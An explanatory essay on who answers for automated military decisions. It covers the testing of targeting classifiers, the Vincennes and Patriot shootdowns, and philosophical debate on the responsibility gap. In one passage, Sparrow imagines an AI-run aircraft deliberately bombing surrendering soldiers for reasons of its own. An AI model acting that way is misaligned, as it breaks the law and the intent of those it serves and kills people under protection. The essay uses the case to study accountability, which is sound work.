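# Automated Military Decisions and Who Answers for Them in Industry, Government and the Chain of Command

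## Who takes part when a military decision is automated

An automated military decision is one in which software does part of the work that an analyst, an operator or a commander would otherwise do. The software may search images for targets, rank ways of attacking them, or release a weapon. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that computer aids to decision-making date from the 1970s and that weapons that pick their own targets have existed for decades.

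Programmers once wrote the software's rules by hand, and other programmers could read them. In machine learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), a training process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program's output fits a large set of examples. Those numbers have no plain meaning that an inspector could look up. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components, partly because a small change in the input can produce a large change in the output. The department, usually called the Pentagon (the present administration also uses the name Department of War), therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough and who should gather it.

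Suppose the US Army wants software that flags military vehicles in drone pictures. Engineers call this an image classifier, a program that labels each picture, here as "military vehicle" or "no military vehicle".

### From requirement to use

An army office begins by writing a specification, which states what a system must do, how well, and under what conditions. Suppose the office asks for a classifier that detects vehicles as well as a human analyst does. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense calls such comparisons difficult to establish. The office would have to specify whether it means the best analyst or the average one, at peak performance or over a whole month. So it sets a number that a tester can check. The classifier must label at least 98 of every 100 pictures correctly, in daylight, using images from the army's current drones, which view the ground at an angle.

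The rules for this first step changed recently. American requirements used to pass through a joint review system, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. The Pentagon ordered a significant reform in a memorandum of 7 November 2025, *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (Department of War, 2025), and official slides, *The Joint Force Requirements Process (JFRP)* (2026), give 15 January 2026 as the date when a new process replaced the old one. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reports that the new process gives the individual services more authority and ties requirements more directly to funding. The army would therefore have more say over its own classifier than it had a year earlier.

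A company develops the software. Its staff collect pictures, label them by hand, and train a model on them. A government programme office runs the contract under a programme manager, who must deliver a working product on time and within budget. A portfolio acquisition executive oversees the manager. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth announced this post in November 2025 and described it as the "single accountable official". These executives can move money between programmes and adjust requirements, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force, Space Force Introduce First Acquisition Portfolios in Reform Push*. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives the purpose as delivery "on time and under budget".

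If the classifier labels 95 items in 100 correctly instead of the required 98, an executive who knows the mission may rightly judge that 95 is enough. The guidebook predicts that such trade-offs will become more common with AI. But the same executive is under pressure to deliver, and the easiest way to do that is to lower the requirement.

Two kinds of testing follow. Test and evaluation means gathering data on how a system behaves and judging the data against stated criteria. Developmental testing takes place during design, mainly to find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. The developer and the programme office usually run it. For the classifier, testers would feed the model labelled pictures not used in its training and count the errors.

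In operational testing, a body independent of the programme has typical military users try the system in realistic conditions. Soldiers would use the classifier on their own equipment, tired and in a hurry, with the drone feed dropping out. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the operational testers also keep a set of test data that the developer never sees. It must include unfamiliar examples, so that a company cannot tune its product to the test. The testers must also check whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual concentrates on systems that learn from labelled examples, as the classifier does, and excludes generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The most senior official in operational testing is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whom Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of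 AI-Enabled Systems*, describes as the Secretary's senior adviser on such testing.

Lawyers take part at several points. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, described their role in the supporting document to its October 2019 *AI Principles* for the military. Military lawyers review a weapon before the government acquires it, to check that it complies with the law of war. It is less clear whether a classifier needs this review, because it destroys nothing by itself. In their 2026 policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the review should be mandatory for software that feeds into attacks.

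In the field, a commander decides whether the unit uses the classifier and for what purpose. The command also issues rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom troops may use force. An operator then reviews an image the classifier has flagged, compares it with other available information, and approves or rejects the target. Afterward, Congress, which approves the funding, can summon officials, courts-martial can try service members, and civil courts can hear claims for damages.

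### Meeting the specification and serving the purpose

Engineers separate two checks that ordinary speech runs together. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that it serves its real purpose. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of "validation data", meaning pictures they use to tune a model during training, which is a different thing.)

The classifier could pass the first check and fail the second. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 test pictures contain a military vehicle, and that the classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 empty pictures. It has then labelled 90 + 9,801 = 9,891 pictures correctly. That is an accuracy of 98.9 per cent, so it passes verification, because the army asked for 98.

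The operator sees only the 189 flagged pictures. Of these, 90 show a military vehicle, so more than half of the alarms are false. A program that flagged nothing would have labelled all 9,900 empty pictures correctly and scored 99 per cent, higher than the real classifier on the army's own measure. The Department of Defense makes the same point in its guidebook with an imaginary predictor of terrorist attacks that always predicts no attack, which is useless even though it is right 99.99999 per cent of the time.

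Testers have two better measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or 48 per cent. Recall is the share of real vehicles that the classifier finds, here 90 per cent. Raising one usually lowers the other, and testers cannot use statistics to choose the balance, because a missed missile launcher and a bombed lorry are different harms. Only the people who will use the system, and those who answer for its use, can say how many bombed lorries they would accept to avoid missing a launcher. An army office that writes "98 per cent accuracy" leaves that decision to an engineer by default.

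Test conditions matter as much as the measures used. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first did well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above, its accuracy fell to about 25 per cent, while its confidence score was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, and therefore the people who had chosen it.

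Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for finding objects in imagery, had a similar weakness. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times cited in 2026 put its accuracy at roughly 60 per cent, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Both sets of figures are old for this field, so they are not a reliable measure of what current systems can do, but they do show that a system can perform much worse in some conditions than its overall score suggests. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures of a system may not track its performance in operations, and recommends that testers keep revising their metrics.

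### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Suppose that a year after the classifier goes into service, one unit receives a new drone whose camera points straight down. The classifier flags a grain lorry as a missile launcher, the operator approves the target, and the strike kills the driver. Who answers for the strike depends on what we mean by "answers".

Accountability, as Bovens defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), is a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A press officer who reads out a statement of regret is not giving an account in this sense, but the unit's commander is when he or she answers to an investigating general who can end the commander's career.

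Responsibility has two meanings, which people often confuse when they argue about military AI. In the forward-looking sense, a person or organisation is responsible for a task if it is theirs to do. Department of Defense rules, for example, require the programme manager to plan, before a system enters service, which later events will trigger new operational tests. A new camera angle is clearly such an event, so the manager's office is responsible for noticing it. In the backward-looking sense, the responsible person is the one who deserves praise or blame for what happened. If the system fails at the new angle, that could be someone else, such as an engineer at the company who knew that every training picture came from a slanted camera and told no one.

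Liability is exposure to a legal penalty or to paying damages. The operator faces a court martial only if approving the strike broke military law, and an honest mistake may not. If outsiders harmed by the company's product sue it, the government may cover the cost, because it indemnifies some defence suppliers against such claims. The Defense Innovation Board observed that this practice may encourage some contractors to take more risks in development. If the strike was wrongful, international law treats it as an act of the United States, regardless of who launched it.

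So the commander is accountable, the manager had the task, the engineer may deserve the blame, and the state may be liable. Everyone may also have done a reasonable job, even though the driver died. Philosophers call the alleged result a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody fairly deserves the blame. The criminal law on command responsibility makes commanders answer for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, so it does not apply when no subordinate committed a crime.

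The Board divided responsibility into three layers. The first covers everyone with authority over design, requirements, purchase, testing and training. The second covers commanders and operators during hostilities, and the third covers the remedies that come after. The Board added that commanders can be responsible for using a system only if they know enough about how it behaves, much as a patient's consent counts only if it is informed. In the case of the lorry, if nobody told the unit about the camera angle, the blame moves up the chain towards the people who knew or should have asked. The Board also complained that organisations tend to trace responsibility only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late.

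### Advice and autonomy

The classifier is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If the classifier were connected to a missile and the operator removed, the same software would become part of an autonomous weapon.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover systems labelled as decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think this rests on a mistaken belief that such software leaves human judgement intact. They write in their memo that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". In their example, a system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of harm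 to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks the system for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area, and the system suggests a munition with a larger blast. People make every choice in this example, but the software assembled the list they chose from and calculated the harm they weighed.

A high volume of flags makes this worse. An operator who receives 200 flags in a ten-hour shift has three minutes for each. With 2,000 flags, the operator has eighteen seconds, enough to look at a picture but not to find a second source. Automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, also reduces scrutiny. An operator who approves everything adds a delay and a signature but doesn't change which targets are attacked. In its 2026 campaign in Iran, the US carried out precision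 strikes at a higher rate than ever before in its modern history, according to RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, which links the pace to the wide use of AI.

Errors can also be hard to spot. After a US Air Force trial of software that drafts plans of attack, an official told Breaking Defense (2025) that the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He concluded that a human would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. That is sensible, but such a check takes expertise and time, and the reason for buying the software was to save time.

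Wood and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons and software that nominates targets should be treated separately because they go wrong in different ways. With many autonomous weapons, people have already fixed the kind of target and the limits of the attack, and the main worry is whether the machine will reliably do what they intended. With software that nominates targets, the worry is that people hand over the choice of who may die while appearing to keep it. There are also mixed cases, in which a weapon launched under human control becomes autonomous before impact. For example, some Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack alone if jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

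Four questions apply to all of these systems: who set the requirement, who tested against it, who approved use, and who bore the consequences. In the case of the lorry, an army office chose a measure that a useless program could have met, and the testers worked with slanted pictures because the specification listed no others. An official approved use when releasing the software to the army, and an operator did so again when accepting a single target. The driver, who had no part in any of these decisions, bore the consequences first, followed by whoever lost a post, stood trial or paid.

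## Two air-defence errors: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Air defence was among the first tasks that armed forces gave to computers, because a crew may have only minutes to stop an incoming missile. The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot, which both entered service in the 1980s, track aircraft and missiles by radar and follow rules that programmers wrote. In their most automatic modes, both fire unless a person intervenes. Crews using each system have killed people they never meant to attack, and the official inquiries recorded in detail what the screens displayed and what the crews believed.

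### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. At 10.17 local time an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a shared civil and military airport. Seven minutes later the Vincennes hit the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. In the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

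Aegis measured each aircraft's course, speed and altitude. Four large screens in the ship's operations room displayed the tracks as symbols that operators could label, but could not display altitude. Operators had to read that from a small panel of figures at their own consoles. Aegis also could not tell an airliner from a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so.

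People therefore had to identify the aircraft, and they relied partly on a radio exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. Civil and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus answered in Mode III with the same code from take-off until the missiles struck.

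An operator first labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. He then saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced a possible F-14 over the internal network. Another operator typed "F-14" beside the symbol on the large screen.

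The reply was probably genuine, but it came from a different aircraft. The supervisor had selected the Airbus at take-off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship, but the zone from which his equipment collected IFF replies stayed over the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military plane parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered.

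Captain Will Rogers told his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that he intended to fire on an approaching F-14 at 20 nautical miles. Less was aboard another ship in Bahrain and had no live data to check the report against. He agreed but told Rogers to warn the aircraft first. The crew broadcast warnings on the military and civil distress frequencies, some addressed to an "Iranian fighter" and others to an "unknown aircraft". Fogarty found that such warnings did not make clear to pilots which aircraft the ship meant. He also thought the Airbus pilot was probably not listening to the distress channel because he was busy with the climb and air traffic control.

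Some people suspected that the plane was an airliner. One man in the operations room jumped up and called it a "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Aboard the nearby frigate USS Sides, two crew members thought it was a pilgrimage flight. One recalled that they had told the officer directing the frigate's weapons, but the officer did not remember hearing it.

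Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. At about 15 miles, the crewman responsible for keeping the warfare officers informed began reporting, and eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Rogers's adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the figures on his own console, which would have shown the plane climbing. Rogers turned the firing key, and the missiles struck the Airbus at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway.

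### Why the crew and the data diverged

A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist attributed the false reports of a descent to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already sure what is happening may disregard information that does not fit. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibility that the crewman had read out the range, which was falling, and his listeners had mistaken it for altitude. The inquiry never settled the matter.

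Conditions on the ship made either mistake easier. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the Vincennes turned so hard at 30 knots to aim the other that books fell from the desks. Rogers was watching the gunboats and had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding to fire. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left the usual coordinator's post to a man who had not finished qualifying for it. The officer beside him also had to report to headquarters by radio.

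The US Department of Defense report does not support two claims made in some later accounts. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), states that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian aircraft. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, repeat this and treat the case as an example of algorithm aversion, the habit of rejecting automated advice in favour of one's own judgement. Aegis had the right altitude and IFF code, but it had not identified the plane as an airliner, and the label on the screen read "F-14" because a person had typed it. The adviser did not distrust the machine; he said he had no reason to doubt his colleagues, and he never looked for himself. The error began when the crew took an IFF reading at face value.

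The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, called the last report of a descent possibly "pivotal". Crowe doubted it, arguing that even without the F-14 label, the plane would have been an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the decisive choice was the rule that unidentified aircraft were presumed hostile until proven otherwise, and no operator on the ship had made that rule.

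### Two aircraft lost to Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The software classifies each object it tracks by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The manufacturer, Raytheon, has described this as automated operation with human "override", according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

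Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend-or-foe (IFF) query and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The two men aboard the Tornado died instantly. *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, in the Los Angeles Times, names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

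The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight groups of contributory factors listed by the British board of inquiry. The first was the classification rule. It was based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so it was broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The board thought it should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

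Identification failed at both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted transponder worked when ground crew tested it before take-off, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen could follow the procedures for flying home without IFF only if they knew about the fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew talked to headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

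If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms.

Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this precaution contributed to the next loss.

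On 2 April 2003, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier over central Iraq. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified its headquarters, which designated the jet's path as a missile track, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database of the military's findings. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. The officer directing the engagement ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was available. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

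A third aircraft was nearly lost on 24 March. The Los Angeles Times reported that a battery locked its radar on an American F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery without injuring anyone.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, a recall of 100 per cent. But two of the eleven engagements by American units destroyed friendly aircraft, a precision of 82 per cent. The Board pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile engaged. The 60 or so batteries in the field could have observed friendly aircraft up to 2.5 million times, so an error rate of one in a million would still produce two or three false targets.

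### Who had known

Hawley was not surprised, because before the army fielded Patriot in 1984 he had worked on studies suggesting that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. Its firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to fight nuclear missiles at the edge of space, while Patriot worked in crowded skies, where misidentification was far more likely. Early guidance told crews not to use the mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because people could not manage such engagements quickly enough by hand. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army returned from the war confident. In 1992 Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode, without success.

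*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, reports that operational tests had also revealed misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the fault, and the findings never entered operator training or tactics. Hawley writes that users either did not hear of the problem or heard and did little about it. The Defense Science Board said the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members remained "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

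Testers had therefore found and reported the fault, but they could not rewrite the software or forbid a firing mode. The people who could do so allowed the system to be used in the war unchanged.

The Vincennes inquiry records warnings that came from operations rather than tests. On 8 June 1988 another American ship, USS Halyburton, challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and came close to another airliner. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. The regional naval command first sent its ships airline timetables on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to airliners, so a crew could easily come to expect a challenged plane to be military. Fogarty also found that the navy had designed its identification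 methods mainly for the open ocean, but more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the Gulf region each week. The Vincennes had been deployed in such a hurry that it missed two of the exercises that normally prepared ships for the area.

### Who answered for the losses

Fogarty was a senior officer at Central Command, and its head, Crist, had appointed him. Rogers and Less had to explain their conduct to a forum, in Bovens's sense, but that forum was part of the organisation that had directed the operation. Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the facts he had, but sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure for failing to check his information. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the adviser as Commander Lustig.

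Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered the letter withdrawn. It was "non-punitive", meaning a private lesson that would stay out of the adviser's record, and Crowe had argued that publicity made this impossible. He also thought the adviser had done nothing culpable. The navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of Merit for his command of the ship.

Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle. His first account had been wrong on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that he had described the plane as diving outside its airway, while Fogarty's evidence showed it climbing inside the airway. Iran maintains that the Americans acted recklessly after provoking its forces. President Ronald Reagan expressed deep regret in a diplomatic note, and the two governments reached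 an agreement in 1996, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*. Under it, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Relatives had also sued the companies behind Aegis, without success.

In the Tornado case, the British board found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, and it counted those rules among the causes. The defence minister, Ivor Caplin, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame" (Caplin, 2004). In the F/A-18 case, an American army board recommended a general's reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because both crews had done what the army trained them to do. Some scholars call a person in that officer's position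 a moral crumple zone. White's widow sued Raytheon in 2007.

Hawley's objection is persuasive when applied to the officer. The designers who wrote too broad a classification rule, and the managers who left a known fault in place, had far more time to think than he did. But if an inquiry spreads the causes over twenty years and a dozen offices, it may end without anyone having to answer for a particular decision. The British board came close to that result, though its twelve recommendations did lead to repairs.

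### Army and navy practice, and what changed

CSET finds that the navy's Aegis and the army's Patriot can both identify tracks, recommend targets and fire by themselves, but that the two services used them differently. The army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and its training consisted largely of rote drills. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. On an Aegis ship, several sailors share the work of identifying a track, and the navy taught them that the equipment could fail. CSET concludes that the army relied more on the system and the navy more on the human, and that neither approach removed the risk.

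The two cultures did differ in practice, but this does not establish that either one caused its accident. The incidents were fifteen years apart, and the Patriot crews were guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to think than a single approaching plane. CSET's evidence for the navy's scepticism includes a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes. According to the same passage, sailors who are short of time and lack a correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". The navy was therefore still teaching the assumption behind the first label on Flight 655.

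The inquiries led to changes. Carlucci approved recommendations that the navy consider displaying altitude on the large screens, study how to make the IFF zone follow the selected aircraft, and train crews against targets that behave like airliners. British commanders called for cockpit warnings of every kind of IFF failure and a transponder check on each aircraft after take-off. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence reported that this work was under way.

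The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, with new software, displays and training to match. Hawley's team also urged the army to make its crews more expert. The army wrote a new version of the software to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, reported a further user trial of a later version between May 2012 and January 2013. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the army still did not fully understand how much more easily Patriot could misidentify a target than the nuclear-war system its automatic mode came from.

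## The responsibility gap and a proposal to divide responsibility among regulator, engineer and commander

People wrote the rule that led Patriot to classify a landing jet as a missile, so a British board could judge that rule too broad. In principle, the people who wrote it could have had to defend it. A system that learns from examples has no such written rule. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) asked who is responsible for what such a machine does, and named the problem.

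He begins with the premise that we hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual, which lists what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual accepts the results, and the maker answers only if the machine does something else. If a candle burns a house down, we blame the person who lit it, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer.

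If a machine keeps learning after delivery, no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The maker could not have predicted the delay or ruled it out, because the lift learns by trial and error. Matthias thinks society cannot do without these machines and will have to find a new way of dealing with their mistakes.

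### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, raises the problem for war by imagining an uncrewed aircraft, run by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are plainly surrendering. The machine has not malfunctioned. It has accurate information and reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the killing would frighten onlookers. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge.

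He argues from the premise that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the people it kills, above all civilians. An army that fails this condition treats its enemies "like vermin", he writes, and the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. There is also a practical reason for the condition, since courts cannot prosecute a war crime without a suspect.

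Sparrow then rules out the programmers. They deserve blame if they were negligent, but the atrocity could happen without negligence. They may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the buyer took on the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

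Sparrow accepts that a commander can answer for the weapons of 2007, such as missiles that steer themselves, but not for a machine that really chooses its own targets. He reasons about the missiles as he does about long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts that some shells will land off target and answers for the deaths they cause. If the machine chose the targets, the officer's orders would influence the choice without determining it, so punishing the officer becomes less fair the more the machine decides.

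The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we can blame something only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer that we would take as seriously as a person's. A machine with that capacity would have the moral standing of a soldier, so armies would gain nothing by sending it to war in a soldier's place.

Sparrow compares such weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but do not understand enough to bear the blame. An army that used the weapons would have to either hold no one responsible for some deaths or punish officers for things they could not control. He concludes that using them would be unethical. He adds that a version of the problem arises even when a person approves each attack but relies on a computer's labels, as a pilot does when a display marks other aircraft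 as friend or foe. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in much the same position.

### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow's demand for a responsible person goes further than the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* points out that the law of armed conflict gives civilians no remedy for lawful collateral damage, and that investigators of combat incidents often cannot establish who was responsible. If armies may send human soldiers to war under these conditions, Sparrow needs a reason to hold machines to a stricter standard. He argues that human accidents of this kind are exceptions, while an autonomous weapon would typically leave nobody to blame. His argument holds only if he is right about programmers and commanders.

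Programmers cannot foresee each choice a learning machine will make, but they can estimate how often it goes wrong and answer for that error rate. Holland Michel (2024), in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, objects that nobody can blame engineers who acted in good faith for a fault that no one knew about. That is fair if no reasonable test would have found the fault, but it does not excuse engineers who never looked for faults.

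In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the comparison with child soldiers to argue, against Sparrow, that commanders can be responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. The children may not be fully responsible for the killings, but Kony and his lieutenants plainly are, because they armed the children and led them into operations where unjust killings were likely. Similarly, it is negligent to hand a learner driver the keys and stay at home.

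In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter published in May 2026, Filler argues from military practice that delegating a task to software leaves the commander just as responsible. The US Navy, for example, relieves a captain of command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep in her cabin. Filler also argues that commanders must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, so they may not use one that they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. In practice, this rule, like Sparrow's, would keep a truly unpredictable machine from being used. If an officer launched one anyway, Sparrow would think it unfair to blame the officer for the machine's choices, while Filler would blame the officer for launching it. Filler's argument is stronger here, since the officer controlled the launch, but it is weaker where the officer had good reason to trust the weapon.

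Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, by a sort of "blank check". The victims' relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, but not why the machine chose as it did. Accepting punishment also does not make the volunteer guilty.

Sparrow's premise about machines is the safest of the four, because punishing a program that labels drone pictures would achieve nothing that retraining or withdrawing it would not. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* takes seriously the idea of holding the machine itself responsible, which may make sense one day.

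His list of candidates contains two kinds of individual and a machine, but no army, ministry or state. A state can apologise, pay compensation and change its rules even when none of its officials did wrong. *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* quotes the British government's position that humanitarian law already regulates how states develop and buy weapons, and that autonomy leaves no gap in it. But states cannot go to prison, and a ministry that pays compensation from taxes without examining its own decisions has little reason to make better ones. The relatives also need an inquiry if they are to learn who decided and why.

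Sparrow later based his case against such weapons more on respect than on blame. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he concedes that the theoretical basis for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but argues that it is strong enough to support a ban.

### A tolerated rate of failure

Simpson and Müller propose to treat an autonomous weapon as we treat a bridge. A public authority decides what the bridge must withstand, such as vehicles of up to five tons, earthquakes up to a certain strength and a hundred years of use. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the tolerance level. Engineers have to design and build to it, an official inspects the work, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If the bridge falls because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If a seven-ton lorry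 brings it down, the driver is to blame. But if it falls in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody may be to blame, because a bridge strong enough for that flood would have cost money that could have done more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the maker met the standard. Simpson and Müller's example is the malaria drug mefloquine. If a regulator accepts hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, one patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug fell short, and the regulator has to count cases across everyone who takes it.

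Responsibility for weapons would be divided in the same way. The authority sets how reliably the weapon must attack only legitimate targets, engineers answer for meeting that standard, and commanders answer for using the weapon only in the conditions it is licensed for. The standard must pass two moral tests. Civilians on the other side must face less risk from a force that includes the machines than from an all-human one, and the risk must be as low as engineers can feasibly make it, which means the authority must require a flawless weapon if one is possible.

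Suppose a defence ministry licenses a drone to hunt armoured vehicles by itself in daylight and open country. The ministry tolerates one civilian vehicle in every 100 vehicles attacked, which is close to a figure that Simpson and Müller mention. Human crews make the same number of attacks in the same conditions and hit two civilian vehicles in every 100. No engineer knows how to get the drone's rate below one in 100. The tolerance therefore passes both tests.

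Suppose instead that the ministry is in a hurry and tolerates five in 100. If the engineers meet that standard and the commanders keep to the licence, but civilians die at more than twice the rate they would with human crews, the ministry is to blame. Simpson and Müller would excuse the engineers if they had no reason to know that the legal standard was too lax.

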